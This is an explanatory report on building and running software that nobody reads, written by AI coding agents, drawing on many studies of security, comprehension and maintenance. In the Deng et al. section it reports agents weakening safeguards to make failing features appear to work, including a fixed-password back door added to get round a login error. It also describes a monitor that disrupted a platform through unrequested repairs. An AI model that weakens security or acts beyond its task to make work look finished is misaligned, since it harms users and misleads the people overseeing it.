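People rarely read compiled code, as supporters of using code without reading it point out, but compilers first had to be shown to be reliable. A programming language's rules define what a program should do, so testers can compile the same program with two compilers and compare the results. In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by doing this with randomly generated programs. They found no such bugs in the proved part of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the original program requires.

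Compilers also benefit from wide use. Millions of programs pass through the same compiler, so somebody is likely to notice a fault, and one repair fixes it for everyone. An agent writes new code for each request, so nobody but the theatre may ever use its waiting list program.

The larger difference is that a compiler doesn't guess at intent. If the source code refunds the booking fee, so will the compiled program. An agent working from the manager's one-sentence request has to choose whether to refund it, and comparing two compilers wouldn't reveal a wrong choice. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, similarly notes that agents turn unrestricted natural language, sometimes from untrusted sources, into running code.

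The comparison works better when an exact reference exists. If the theatre asks an agent to translate its old site into another programming language without changing what it does, the theatre can send both versions the same requests and check the new site's responses against the old site's. StrongDM's copies of Slack and Okta are a similar case. For a new feature, the theatre has no old version to compare against.

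### Who is legally responsible for code nobody has read

The Stanford analysis asks who would be liable if an error in unread code made a security system fail: the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. It argues that product liability, professional licensing and contractual warranties developed without such software in mind. Even if the seller honestly described how it had checked the software, customers would struggle to judge that description, because no standard defines how high a satisfaction score must be.

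Despite that uncertainty, the customer still has someone to sue. The customer's contract is normally with the seller, who can't escape its promises by pointing out that an agent wrote the code. The harder question is how much the seller promised. According to the Stanford analysis, software is still sold under the old terms, which offer it "as is" and limit the seller's liability, whether dozens of engineers reviewed the code or nobody did.

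Contracts can't exclude every claim. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. A person who suffers an injury, damage to property or loss of personal data because of a defect can claim from the manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Whether someone read the code therefore matters little under that law. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a missing refund.

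StrongDM's new owner, Delinea, now sells a way to put a person back into the process. In March, Delinea and Yubico, which makes physical security keys, announced a system that can stop a software factory from releasing anything until a particular person approves the release with a key (Delinea and Yubico, 2026). This records who gave permission, which could help settle a dispute inside a company. It doesn't show that the person understood the software, and someone who approves fifty releases a day probably doesn't understand each one.

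The Stanford analysis suggests that sellers might eventually offer warranties based on satisfaction scores or on how closely the test copies match the real services. No seller had done so when the analysis appeared in February 2026, partly because insurers had no category for software that no person had reviewed. A theatre that builds its own ticket site with an agent has no seller to give it a warranty. It owes its customers their refunds with or without one, and whether it can recover any of that money from the AI company depends largely on terms that company wrote.

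## Evidence from people who built software without reading the code

People who can't read code can now build small web applications and get most of the on-screen features they ask for to work. The evidence is much less favorable for the parts they can't see, such as backups and the rules about who may read which data.

### Programmers and non-programmers with the same agents

The best evidence would come from a trial that gave programmers and non-programmers the same agents and the same work. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) describes such a trial, which Stanford researchers designed for a single day in August 2026. They randomly assigned AI tools to 6,806 employees of a large IT services company based in India, including 2,556 "non-coders" from departments such as sales and marketing. Each person got 14 tasks that added features to an internal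 application, and hidden tests graded the code. Seven tasks came with a formal specification, and the other seven came with the transcript of an interview in which someone without technical knowledge explained what they needed.

The trial could therefore show whether non-coders fall further behind when they have to work out the requirements themselves. The public registry lists it as completed but gives no results. Any results will apply only to tasks on which agents need help, because the researchers removed every task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given only the formal specification.

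*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) reports the results of a smaller experiment, in which 100 students in Zurich built small web applications on a platform that hid the code. The students copied a sample application, added features to another, and built a third so unlike ordinary software that they had to describe it feature by feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score was 0.45 and the best was 0.83. Full marks were possible, since the researchers had made the sample applications with the same tool. But the session lasted an hour and three quarters and included three other tests, so many students may have run short of time.

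Students who did better on a computer science test also did better at vibe coding (a correlation of 0.39), and so did better writers (0.29). When the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability, the correlation with computer science fell to 0.28 but remained statistically significant, while the correlation with writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant. Training in computer science therefore seems to help people even when they can't see the code, perhaps because it teaches them to break a problem into parts and look for cases that might fail.

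These students had all taken an introductory computer science course, so they were not complete beginners. The model, Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, is far behind current agents. In a newer experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with agents submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well. That fits the small differences between occupations that Anthropic found in Claude Code sessions. The gap in getting a requested feature to work seems modest, but none of these comparisons measured whether the result was secure or lasted.

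### Vibe Code Bench

Another way to estimate what someone gets without reading the code is to test a model with no person involved. Vibe Code Bench, from the company Vals AI, gives a model a short specification for a web application and up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build it. Tests then operate the finished application through its screens. The application passes a test if at least 90% of the steps succeed, and the overall score averages the test results across applications. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports October 2026 scores ranging from 86.17% to 92.39% for nine recent models.

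A score of 90% is the average share of tests passed, not the share of applications that are correct. Suppose the theatre's site has 20 tests and passes each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 20 is only 12%. The same calculation gives 5% for the lowest score in October and 21% for the highest. Real failures often occur together, since a broken login can fail many tests at once. With the same 90% average, as many as 90% of the applications could pass everything if the failures all fell in the same few applications, but none would if each application failed exactly two of its 20 tests.

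The scoring rule for a single test is also generous. For example, a site would still get full credit on a ten-step test of its refund page if it failed only the last step, which checks that the site confirms the money has gone back to the card.

In other ways the benchmark is harder than real use, because in practice the manager could report the broken refund to the agent and ask for another attempt. But the benchmark provides a specification and a ready working environment, which the manager would otherwise have to prepare. Malo and colleagues also point out that the scores leave out security, connections to other systems and continued operation.

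The manager can report only the faults that somebody notices. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, compared agents with chatbots at programming statistical analyses. They call a failure loud if the program doesn't run or doesn't return every result, and silent if it runs but returns a wrong value. The agents removed almost all the loud failures but only about half of the silent ones. If a chatbot produced ten of each, an agent would produce about five failures, nearly all of them silent. A monthly sales report that still counted refunded tickets would be a silent failure, because it would look just like a correct report.

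### A healthcare platform built by someone without software training

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a non-programmer who took on a much harder job. The woman, whom they call the operator, had no formal training in software engineering and used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handles scheduling and payroll, helps with note-taking, and controls access, makes backups and runs audits in the background. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her answers with six months of project records where they could.

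She didn't plan her workflow in advance, but added to it as things went wrong. It came to have six steps:

1. At the start of each session, the coding agent reads the project's rulebook, its lists of tasks and known problems, and instructions for recurring jobs.
2. The operator describes a feature, the agent proposes an approach, and she approves or changes it.
3. The agent writes the code and runs the project's tests.
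4. A second agent, which hasn't seen the first one's conversation, reviews the change.
5. The change goes to staging, a private copy of the platform, where the operator tries it herself.
6. If she is satisfied, she approves its release.

For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question without showing any model the others' answers. She could also have new agents audit large parts of the system. When a check found a real fault, the agent fixed it, looked for similar faults elsewhere and added a test where it made sense. Agents could propose lessons for later sessions, but only the ones she approved stayed.

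The operator left the code and most of the technical review to agents, but she decided what they could change permanently. Nothing reached the working platform without her approval, and permissions kept the agents away from its data. She also told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check a test, the project recreated the original fault and confirmed that the test failed.

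Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with three public lists of security weaknesses and the security rules in US health-privacy law. None of these sources had been used to build the checks. They contained 84 relevant items, of which the checks covered 69 (82%) and missed 15. That is a good result for somebody without training, though the public lists may well have been in the models' training data. Having a check for a weakness also doesn't prove that the platform is free of it.

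Some of the checks turned out to be faulty themselves:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- One audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 80 of 100 checks ran and all 80 passed, a report like that would show 100%.
- One monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform's operation. Ferris and Bonilla consider this the most serious incident.

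Ferris and Bonilla distinguish between results the operator could inspect directly and results she could learn about only from other software. Staging worked well for pages and workflows because she could try them and see whether they did what she wanted. Anyone testing a payroll page, for example, would notice if it lost an entry. The clearest failures involved things she couldn't see. A useless backup can look like a good one until somebody needs it.

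A person who can't read code can still check some of these things directly. At the theatre, the manager could try the following:

| Question | What the manager normally sees | What could still be wrong | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the theatre recover yesterday's orders? | A message that the backup finished | The file is empty or unreadable | Restore it to a spare copy of the site and look for an order |
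| Did last night's audit finish? | A pass rate of 100% | Half of the checks never ran | Compare the number of results with the number of checks |
| Can customers open each other's orders? | Usually nothing | The site shows any order to anyone who changes the order number in the address | Log in as a second customer and try it |

A successful restore is good evidence that the backup works. The attempt to open another customer's order is weaker evidence, because it rules out only the route the manager tried, and an attacker may know others. The automatic repair is a different problem, since the wrong report did harm only because the monitor could act on it. The theatre could have such a monitor send the manager a message instead.

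This is a single case with an unusually careful operator, who helped create both the platform and its checks. Ferris and Bonilla warn that this could make the account too favourable. They did not assess whether the platform complied with the law, and they can't say whether the workflow reduced the number of faults. The reviewing agents used models from the same family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same things.

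Wang, Aramburu Núñez and colleagues describe a second, narrower healthcare case in *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*. Hospital physicists vibe coded an application to track radioactive seeds, which doctors place inside the body to treat cancer. Team members with minimal coding experience could later modify it. The physicists can presumably compare its records with the seeds in storage, so they can see more of the results directly than the operator could. But the team evaluated its own tool, at one institution.

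### Tests in 335 vibe-coded projects

The operator demanded tests and then tested them. In *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?*, Hora, Montandon and Petrillo (2026) examined how common tests are in other vibe-coded software. They searched GitHub in November for projects whose creators call them vibe-coded, kept 335 with at least five stars (users' bookmarks), and compared them with other groups of 335 projects. They also checked whether the projects had pipelines, which run commands automatically when somebody changes the code, and whether the pipeline files mentioned tests.

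| Projects | With test files | With a pipeline that mentions tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vibe-coded | 52.8% | 30% |
| Control group with similar language, age, activity and stars | 57.0% | 41% |
| Popular and recently created | 88.4% | 76% |
| Most popular on GitHub | 94.6% | 85% |

The popular projects are a poor comparison, because thousands of people may depend on them. The control group is a better one, and its rate of test files is close enough to the vibe-coded projects' rate that the difference could easily be chance. However, the control group probably also contains a lot of agent-written code. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 75% of new GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early 2026. The comparison therefore doesn't show that vibe-coded projects have tests about as often as human-written ones.

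The gap is larger for pipelines, which matter more to somebody who doesn't read code. A programmer may remember to run the tests by hand before a release, but the theatre manager may not know that tests exist.

Tests are becoming more common in vibe-coded projects. Of those created in February and March 2025, 18.2% had test files, compared with 72.2% of those created in October and November 2026. Each two-month group averages only about 30 projects, but the yearly share also rose, from 42.9% for all of 2025 to 57.4% for 2026. Hora and colleagues suggest that agents may now routinely write tests without being asked. If so, non-programmers would benefit most, because they are the least likely to ask for them.

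Hora and colleagues counted files but did not examine the quality of the tests. In their study of pull requests, Banik and colleagues found that many tests written by agents check very little. The people who publish such projects on GitHub may also be programmers who chose not to read the code this time.

### Security flaws in 200 public applications

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for faults directly. They collected 9,041 open-source applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that turns descriptions into web applications. An agent had made the first recorded change to each one, and agents accounted for at least 90% of both the changes and the lines of code. The researchers then randomly chose 200 of the 984 web applications in the collection that were open to the public.

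The researchers ran four AI audits on each application, running two agents with each of two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports. The researchers removed duplicates and anything AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent traced how an attacker might use each one and tried a harmless probe, reducing the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined these independently and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

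At least one vulnerability turned up in 182 of the 200 applications, or 91%. Among those 182, the median was six. The researchers rated about two thirds of all the vulnerabilities as critical or high in severity. Three types were the most common:

- **Broken access control** (64% of applications) lets people see or change things they shouldn't, such as another customer's order.
- **Injection** (54%) lets an attacker type something into a form that the site then runs as a command.
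- **Authentication failures** (51.5%) occur when the site doesn't properly check who somebody is.

The researchers also used the code and its history to work out how each vulnerability had arisen. Some of the causes are easy to recognise from the way people vibe code:

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A shortcut for a demonstration | 174 | The application stored login tokens in the browser in a code that anyone can reverse |
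| Protection for only part of the application | 110 | The agent required a key for new functions but left 11 older ones open |
| A repair that weakened a safeguard | 100 | To get round a login error, the agent added a second way in with a fixed password |
| Temporary code that nobody finished | 50 | The login never checked the password, and a note in the code said to add this later |
| An unsafe instruction | 9 | The project's instructions told the agent to hide a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

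The other 743 mostly came from gaps in knowledge, where the agent or the user missed or misunderstood a security requirement. None of the faults in the table would necessarily stop the theatre manager from logging in, buying a ticket and returning it. Someone who always types the right password won't notice that the site never checks it. Judging the software by how it behaves could even contribute to the weakened safeguard. The manager might report that the login doesn't work, and the agent might weaken the safeguard that was blocking it, after which the login would appear to work.

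Small applications had fewer vulnerabilities but more per line of code. Those with up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.22 in those with more than 20,000. A simple waiting-list app is therefore not safe just because it is short. Deng and colleagues found that asking for production-ready code and using a harness with extra security measures helped most, but neither prevented every vulnerability.

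The audits probably missed little, since two outside security researchers reviewed 20 applications without seeing the audit results and found nothing new. The sample is a bigger limitation. It contains only open-source projects, and the markers that agents leave in a project's history show who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it, so some of these applications may have come from programmers who read at least part of the code.

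Comparing these results with human-written software is harder. For reference, Deng and colleagues cite data from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of web security risks, in which 3.74% of applications have broken access control, 3.08% have injection flaws and 2.92% have authentication failures. The rates in the vibe-coded sample are about 17 times as high, but Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because the data differ in scope and in how people looked for faults. Four AI audits followed by attempts to exploit the results could find many flaws that a routine scan would miss. A fair comparison would use the same audits on human-written applications of similar size and age. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much of the 91% is due to vibe coding and how much would appear in any small site built in a week.

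### Data left open to strangers

Some of these weaknesses have exposed real data. Deng and colleagues cite an official 2025 vulnerability record, CVE-2025-48757, for sites generated by Lovable. The sites' databases had inadequate row-level security, the rules that decide which rows of a table each visitor may read, so strangers could access users' data without logging in. The record gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

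A similar mistake affected Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose founder said he had written none of the code himself. The security company Wiz then found that a misconfigured database let anyone read and change all its contents, according to wiwi (2026) in *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷*, an article on the Chinese site ifeng. The database held 35,000 email addresses, private messages between agents, and 1.5 million access tokens, which a stranger could have used to post as any agent on the network. Agents could post, comment and vote, so Moltbook must have looked finished to its users.

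Two larger searches give some idea of how often this happens. In May 2026, the security company Red Access reported 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). Axios confirmed several cases itself, including a shipping company's application that showed which vessels to expect. PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data* (2026) adds that the exposed material included customers' contact details and records of chatbot conversations. In November, Ganglani's *Lovable AI Data Leak* (2026), a second-hand account on a personal blog, described an analysis of 159,041 Lovable applications in which about 4,000, or 2.5%, were leaking data such as passport scans and private messages.

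These percentages are far below 91% because the two searches counted only applications that were already exposing sensitive data, while Deng and colleagues counted any that an attacker could exploit in some way. Many vulnerable applications may hold nothing worth stealing. The 380,000 assets also include many that their makers probably meant to be public, so 1.3% is not a failure rate for applications that were supposed to be private.

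Axios reports that certain tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting, so some of the exposures did not come from faulty code. Many of the exposed applications appeared in Google's search results. Reading every line of the code might not have revealed that an application was public, but opening its address in a browser that wasn't logged in would have. This is one of the few serious risks that a non-programmer can check in a minute, if they know to look for it.

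### The software these studies cover

Almost all of this evidence concerns small, new web applications. In the collection by Deng and colleagues, 96% of the applications were web applications, and games came second with 1%. The median application had 8,254 lines of code and just over eight days between its first and last recorded change. In their review, Siddeeq and colleagues similarly found more reports of prototypes than of software in regular use, and more reports of work on user interfaces than of work on data or machine learning.

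Evidence about non-programmers is even scarcer. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, split equally among non-developers, novice developers and experienced developers. Experienced developers were more likely than non-developers to use it for work (69% versus 28%) and less likely to use it for hobbies (35% versus 65%). A vibe-coded application that a business relies on is therefore more likely to come from someone who could have read the code. For much larger systems, the evidence comes from expert teams, such as those at OpenAI and StrongDM, which designed their own checks before they stopped reading the code.

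The healthcare platform is unusual because a business relied on software that its builder couldn't read. The theatre would rely on its ticket site in the same way, and the site would handle customers' money and addresses. It would also have to work for years, but the longest record of a non-programmer's software in any of these studies covers six months.

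## What is lost when nobody understands the code

The theatre's site could sell tickets and pay refunds for years without anybody understanding its code. Customers would have no reason to care until somebody had to change the site, repair it or explain something it had done. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of software engineers' discussions, found that gaps in understanding become apparent at those moments. It defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what it needs to understand to do its work.

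*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that no one person ever had to understand a whole system, as long as the team shared enough knowledge to change it safely. Programmers used to pick up much of that knowledge by writing the code. In a November 2026 survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), developers reported that they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they worked with AI.

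### A board game built with and without an agent

*(Im)Paired Programming* tested how well people understand a program after an agent has written it for them. 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Each player placed two symbols per turn and won by filling a row or column. Half the students, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

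The agent users finished faster and met more of the 15 requirements. All the students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, which they could no longer see apart from short excerpts in some questions.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces is yours? | 59% | 96% |
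| What is this piece for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second type of question, so the agent users barely recognised their own programs. This is partly because people remember what they typed, and a programmer can understand code they haven't seen before. The third row is more worrying because the students had the piece of code in front of them and often still didn't know what it was for. They were about as good as the chatbot users at predicting the effect of a change.

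### Why the follow-up result reverses

The students then had 20 minutes to add a way to win by occupying all four corners, colour the symbols and build a reset button. Everyone used the chatbot this time, so those who had used the agent had to extend their games without it.

With background knowledge held constant, the agent users scored 3.8 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. A statistical model in *(Im)Paired Programming* divides it into three parts:

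| How using the agent affected the follow-up score | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Through a better first version | +17.7 |
| Through weaker comprehension | −20.4 |
| In any other way | +6.5 |
| Total | +3.8 |

The better first version gave the agent users a head start. Part of this came from the scoring, because a student whose first game could not detect a win at all automatically lost the points for the new four-corner win. If an agent user and a chatbot user had equally good first versions, this 17.7-point advantage would disappear, and the model predicts that the agent user would score 13.9 points lower (6.5 − 20.4).

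This reversal is less certain than the gap in comprehension, because the researchers could randomly assign the tools but not success on the first task. A chatbot user who matched an agent user's first version may have been a stronger programmer in ways the 12-question background quiz missed, and that may explain some of the 13.9 points. The total is close to zero, and it is the more useful figure for somebody who builds a program with an agent and then has to extend it once without one.

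### Smaller gaps in other experiments

The difference is smaller when people have to work more closely with the AI. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of code themselves and produce another with a chat model, then planted faults in the code. Participants found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. People who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension.

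People who code with AI seem to take in less of the work to begin with, rather than mainly forgetting it later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 beginning students three tasks in the programming language C. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for those who could only search the web. But on questions about the work, the ChatGPT users scored 41% compared with 53% straight afterwards, and 39% compared with 52% two days later. If they had mainly been forgetting more, the gap would have grown over those two days, but it hardly changed.

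### Learning to program with AI help

Understanding one program is different from learning a skill that carries over to the next one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the best trial on skills. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had 35 minutes for two tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution.

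Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. They had finished only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Anthropic, which employs one of the researchers, the gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. Engineers need those skills when an agent's code fails.

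Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four engineers who had it do everything finished fastest but averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own way of working, the more curious engineers might have scored well anyway.

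Other trials also found that the effect of AI help depended on how people used it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which those given access to an assistant later scored higher without it, mainly if they had used it to explain concepts. In a group of trials with 1,222 participants, people who had help from AI later performed worse on their own, and the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

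Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, not an agent. Agents make it easier to delegate everything, so they could harm learning more, but this trial can't show that. It also measured learning only once, right after the tasks. If companies also hire fewer beginners, fewer people will get the practice that might make up for any lost learning.

### Naur's view of what a program is

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, or "theory", of how their program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documents are secondary. A programmer who has this theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify its design, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur believed that no set of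 rules could capture that sense of resemblance, so no document could fully pass it on.

Naur's main example is a compiler that one group of programmers had built and a second group wanted to extend for a slightly larger language. The second group had the full code, extensive design notes and access to the original programmers. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the notes discussed at length, and added patches that would have ruined the design. The original group spotted the problems at once and suggested simple alternatives. Later programmers took over the extended compiler without the original group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

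A lost reason could do similar damage at the theatre:

```
CODE      When a customer returns a ticket, wait ten minutes,
          then offer the seat to the next person in line.

REASON    The payment company sometimes cancels a refund a few
          minutes after accepting it. The customer then keeps
          the ticket. (Only a programmer who has left knew this.)

REQUEST   "Make the waiting list faster."

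CHANGE    The agent finds no use for the delay and removes it.

TESTS     All pass. None of them includes a cancelled refund.

RESULT    The next cancelled refund leaves two customers
          with tickets for the same seat.
```

The agent has done what the manager asked, and a person reading the change line by line might approve it too. Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, though it may keep running and producing useful results. People can see that it is dead only when someone requests a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

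Burns, Elbaum and colleagues apply a similar argument to agents in *Beyond Code*, an August 2026 report for the Computing Research Association based on a workshop of software and AI experts. They conclude that the reasons behind design choices are "entirely lost" when AI generates a system, and they expect this to leave future teams unable to maintain it. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement, and "entirely" is too strong for teams that keep their specifications and plans. But they also describe a problem Naur didn't have to consider, because his compiler had once had programmers who understood it, whereas a program written by agents may never have had any.

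### Early speed and lasting complexity

If a team understands its code less well, later changes should take longer. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for this slowdown in 806 open-source projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared them with similar projects that had not adopted Cursor to estimate how each would have developed without it.

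In the first month of using Cursor, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and code complexity, a score meant to reflect how hard code is for a person to follow, rose by about 42%. Both stayed high. Much of the increase came from having more code, but among projects with similar growth, Cursor was still associated with about 9% more complexity.

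Complexity did slow projects down later, but it can't explain why the whole speed gain disappeared. He et al. calculate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to erase it. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor, and the gain did persist in months when developers were still adjusting Cursor's settings. The study also didn't measure how well anyone understood the code, only the code itself. The tools date from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and few of these projects are likely to have had agents like those that now clean up drifting code at OpenAI.

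### Asking an agent to explain the code

An agent can read the ticketing code in minutes and explain any part of it, long after the programmer who designed it has left. The evidence on whether its explanations restore understanding is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the engineers who questioned the assistant about its code did best. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, however, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, compared with 74% for nine who gave it technical instructions about what to write. These groups are very small too, and people may ask for an explanation because they are already lost. General requests such as "explain the whole project" may also teach less than specific questions about code somebody has just read.

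An agent can't reliably explain the reason for a piece of code if that reason isn't in the code. If the manager asks about the ten-minute delay, the agent can describe it correctly and then make a plausible but wrong guess that it gives customers time to change their minds. Asking the agent to explain is therefore enough for software whose purpose is clear from the code, such as a program that adds up ticket prices or converts file formats. It is much less reliable for software that depends on the habits of a payment company or on an agreement among the staff.

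### Recording the reasons

Somebody could have written the reason for the delay next to the code. Burns and colleagues recommend systematically recording how the original intention became a specification and why people made each choice. Agents make such records easy to write, and can read them before every change, which programmers often don't bother to do.

In Naur's compiler example, the second group had the notes and still got the design wrong, which is a reason to be wary of relying on them. That is only one case, and agents may use notes more consistently than those programmers did. The studies of context files and specification files mentioned earlier are not very encouraging, but neither tested whether a recorded reason prevents a wrong change like the one at the theatre.

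A test would protect the ten-minute delay better than a note explaining it. A test that simulates a refund the payment company cancels after five minutes will fail if an agent removes the delay, whether or not the agent has read the reason for it. This works for long-lived software when somebody knows the reason and can write a test for it. If an agent chose ten minutes arbitrarily, the test would only preserve a guess.

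### Leaving maintenance to agents

Perhaps people don't need to understand the code if agents can maintain it. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,377 tasks from real software projects. They removed some of the working code and had an agent write a replacement that passed the existing tests. An agent then had to make a further change to either that replacement or the original human code.

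Agents did worse when they built on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task set, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 71.7% of one set of tasks when it built on human code and 66.7% when it built on agent code. Agents could usually still make the change, but each agent-written change might make the next one a little harder.

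Standard measures of complexity mostly did not account for the difference. The best clues were small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors, which are easy to miss because both versions passed the same tests. This fits Naur's view that two programs can behave alike at first but differ greatly in how they respond to a change. However, people had written the tests for the further change with the human version in mind, which may have given that version an advantage. The models are also about a year old, and Patel and colleagues ran each case only once.

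Agents can therefore maintain code that nobody understands, though somewhat less reliably, when the changes are small and well specified and the tests are good. The experiment covered only one further change per task, so it didn't measure what happens after fifty changes.

### Rebuilding instead of maintaining

If agents can rebuild a program in an afternoon, the theatre might not need to maintain it. Naur would have partly agreed. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover a program's theory from its documents alone, and advised new teams to discard a dead program and solve the problem from scratch. He thought this would probably produce a better program at no greater cost, and agents have since made it far cheaper.

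But Naur expected the new team to build a theory of its own as it worked. If an agent rebuilds the site and nobody follows what it does, still nobody understands the site. The new version will also lack the ten-minute delay unless a specification or test requires it. The old site may have dozens of such details, each added over the years after something went wrong, and the theatre would have to rediscover them as customers ran into the same problems. It would also have to move its existing orders, refunds and waiting lists into the new site without losing any.

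Disposable software is still realistic for much of what people build with agents, since work on many vibe-coded applications stops within days anyway. People can throw away a script that sorts last season's sales, a prototype for a new seating plan or a page for a single festival without ever understanding the code, provided the software holds no important data and a person can check the result. Rebuilding is also fairly safe when an exact reference exists, as with StrongDM's copies of Slack and Okta. The ticket site has no such reference for many of its rules, and it holds orders for performances that haven't taken place yet.

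## Why faster coding yields less extra finished software

When writing code gets faster, the other steps take up most of the remaining time. Even if an agent wrote the code for the theatre's new ticket site in an afternoon, the site wouldn't be ready by the evening because those steps would remain.

### A feature that takes 100 hours

Suppose the waiting list would take 100 hours without agents, 30 of them spent writing code. If an agent writes the code ten times faster, those 30 hours become three and the whole job takes 73. The theatre gets its waiting list 1.37 times as fast. If the code appeared instantly, the job would still take 70 hours, which is 1.43 times as fast. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

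speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the time that goes into coding and s is how many times faster the coding becomes.

The formula holds the other 70 hours constant. But agents often write more code for the same job, and someone may have to review the extra code. Suppose review takes 15 of the 70 hours and grows in proportion to the amount of code.

| Case | Writing | Review | Everything else | Total hours | Speed-up |
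|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 30 | 15 | 55 | 100 | 1 |
| Writing ten times faster | 3 | 15 | 55 | 73 | 1.37 |
| The same, with twice as much code | 3 | 30 | 55 | 88 | 1.14 |
| The same, with three times as much code | 3 | 45 | 55 | 103 | 0.97 |

With 2.8 times as much code, the extra review would cancel the whole gain.

The 30% figure is rough. The blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes about 25–35% of the software development lifecycle. The rest includes debugging and documentation, which agents now also do, so they probably speed up more than 30% of the work. If they made 60% of it ten times faster, the whole job would go 2.2 times as fast. The overall speedup therefore depends more on how much of the work agents can do than on how quickly they do it.

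### How much faster developers work

Randomised trials have found much smaller changes in speed than the tenfold gain in this example. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three trials covering 4,867 developers and found that an early autocomplete tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26%.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) found the opposite. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

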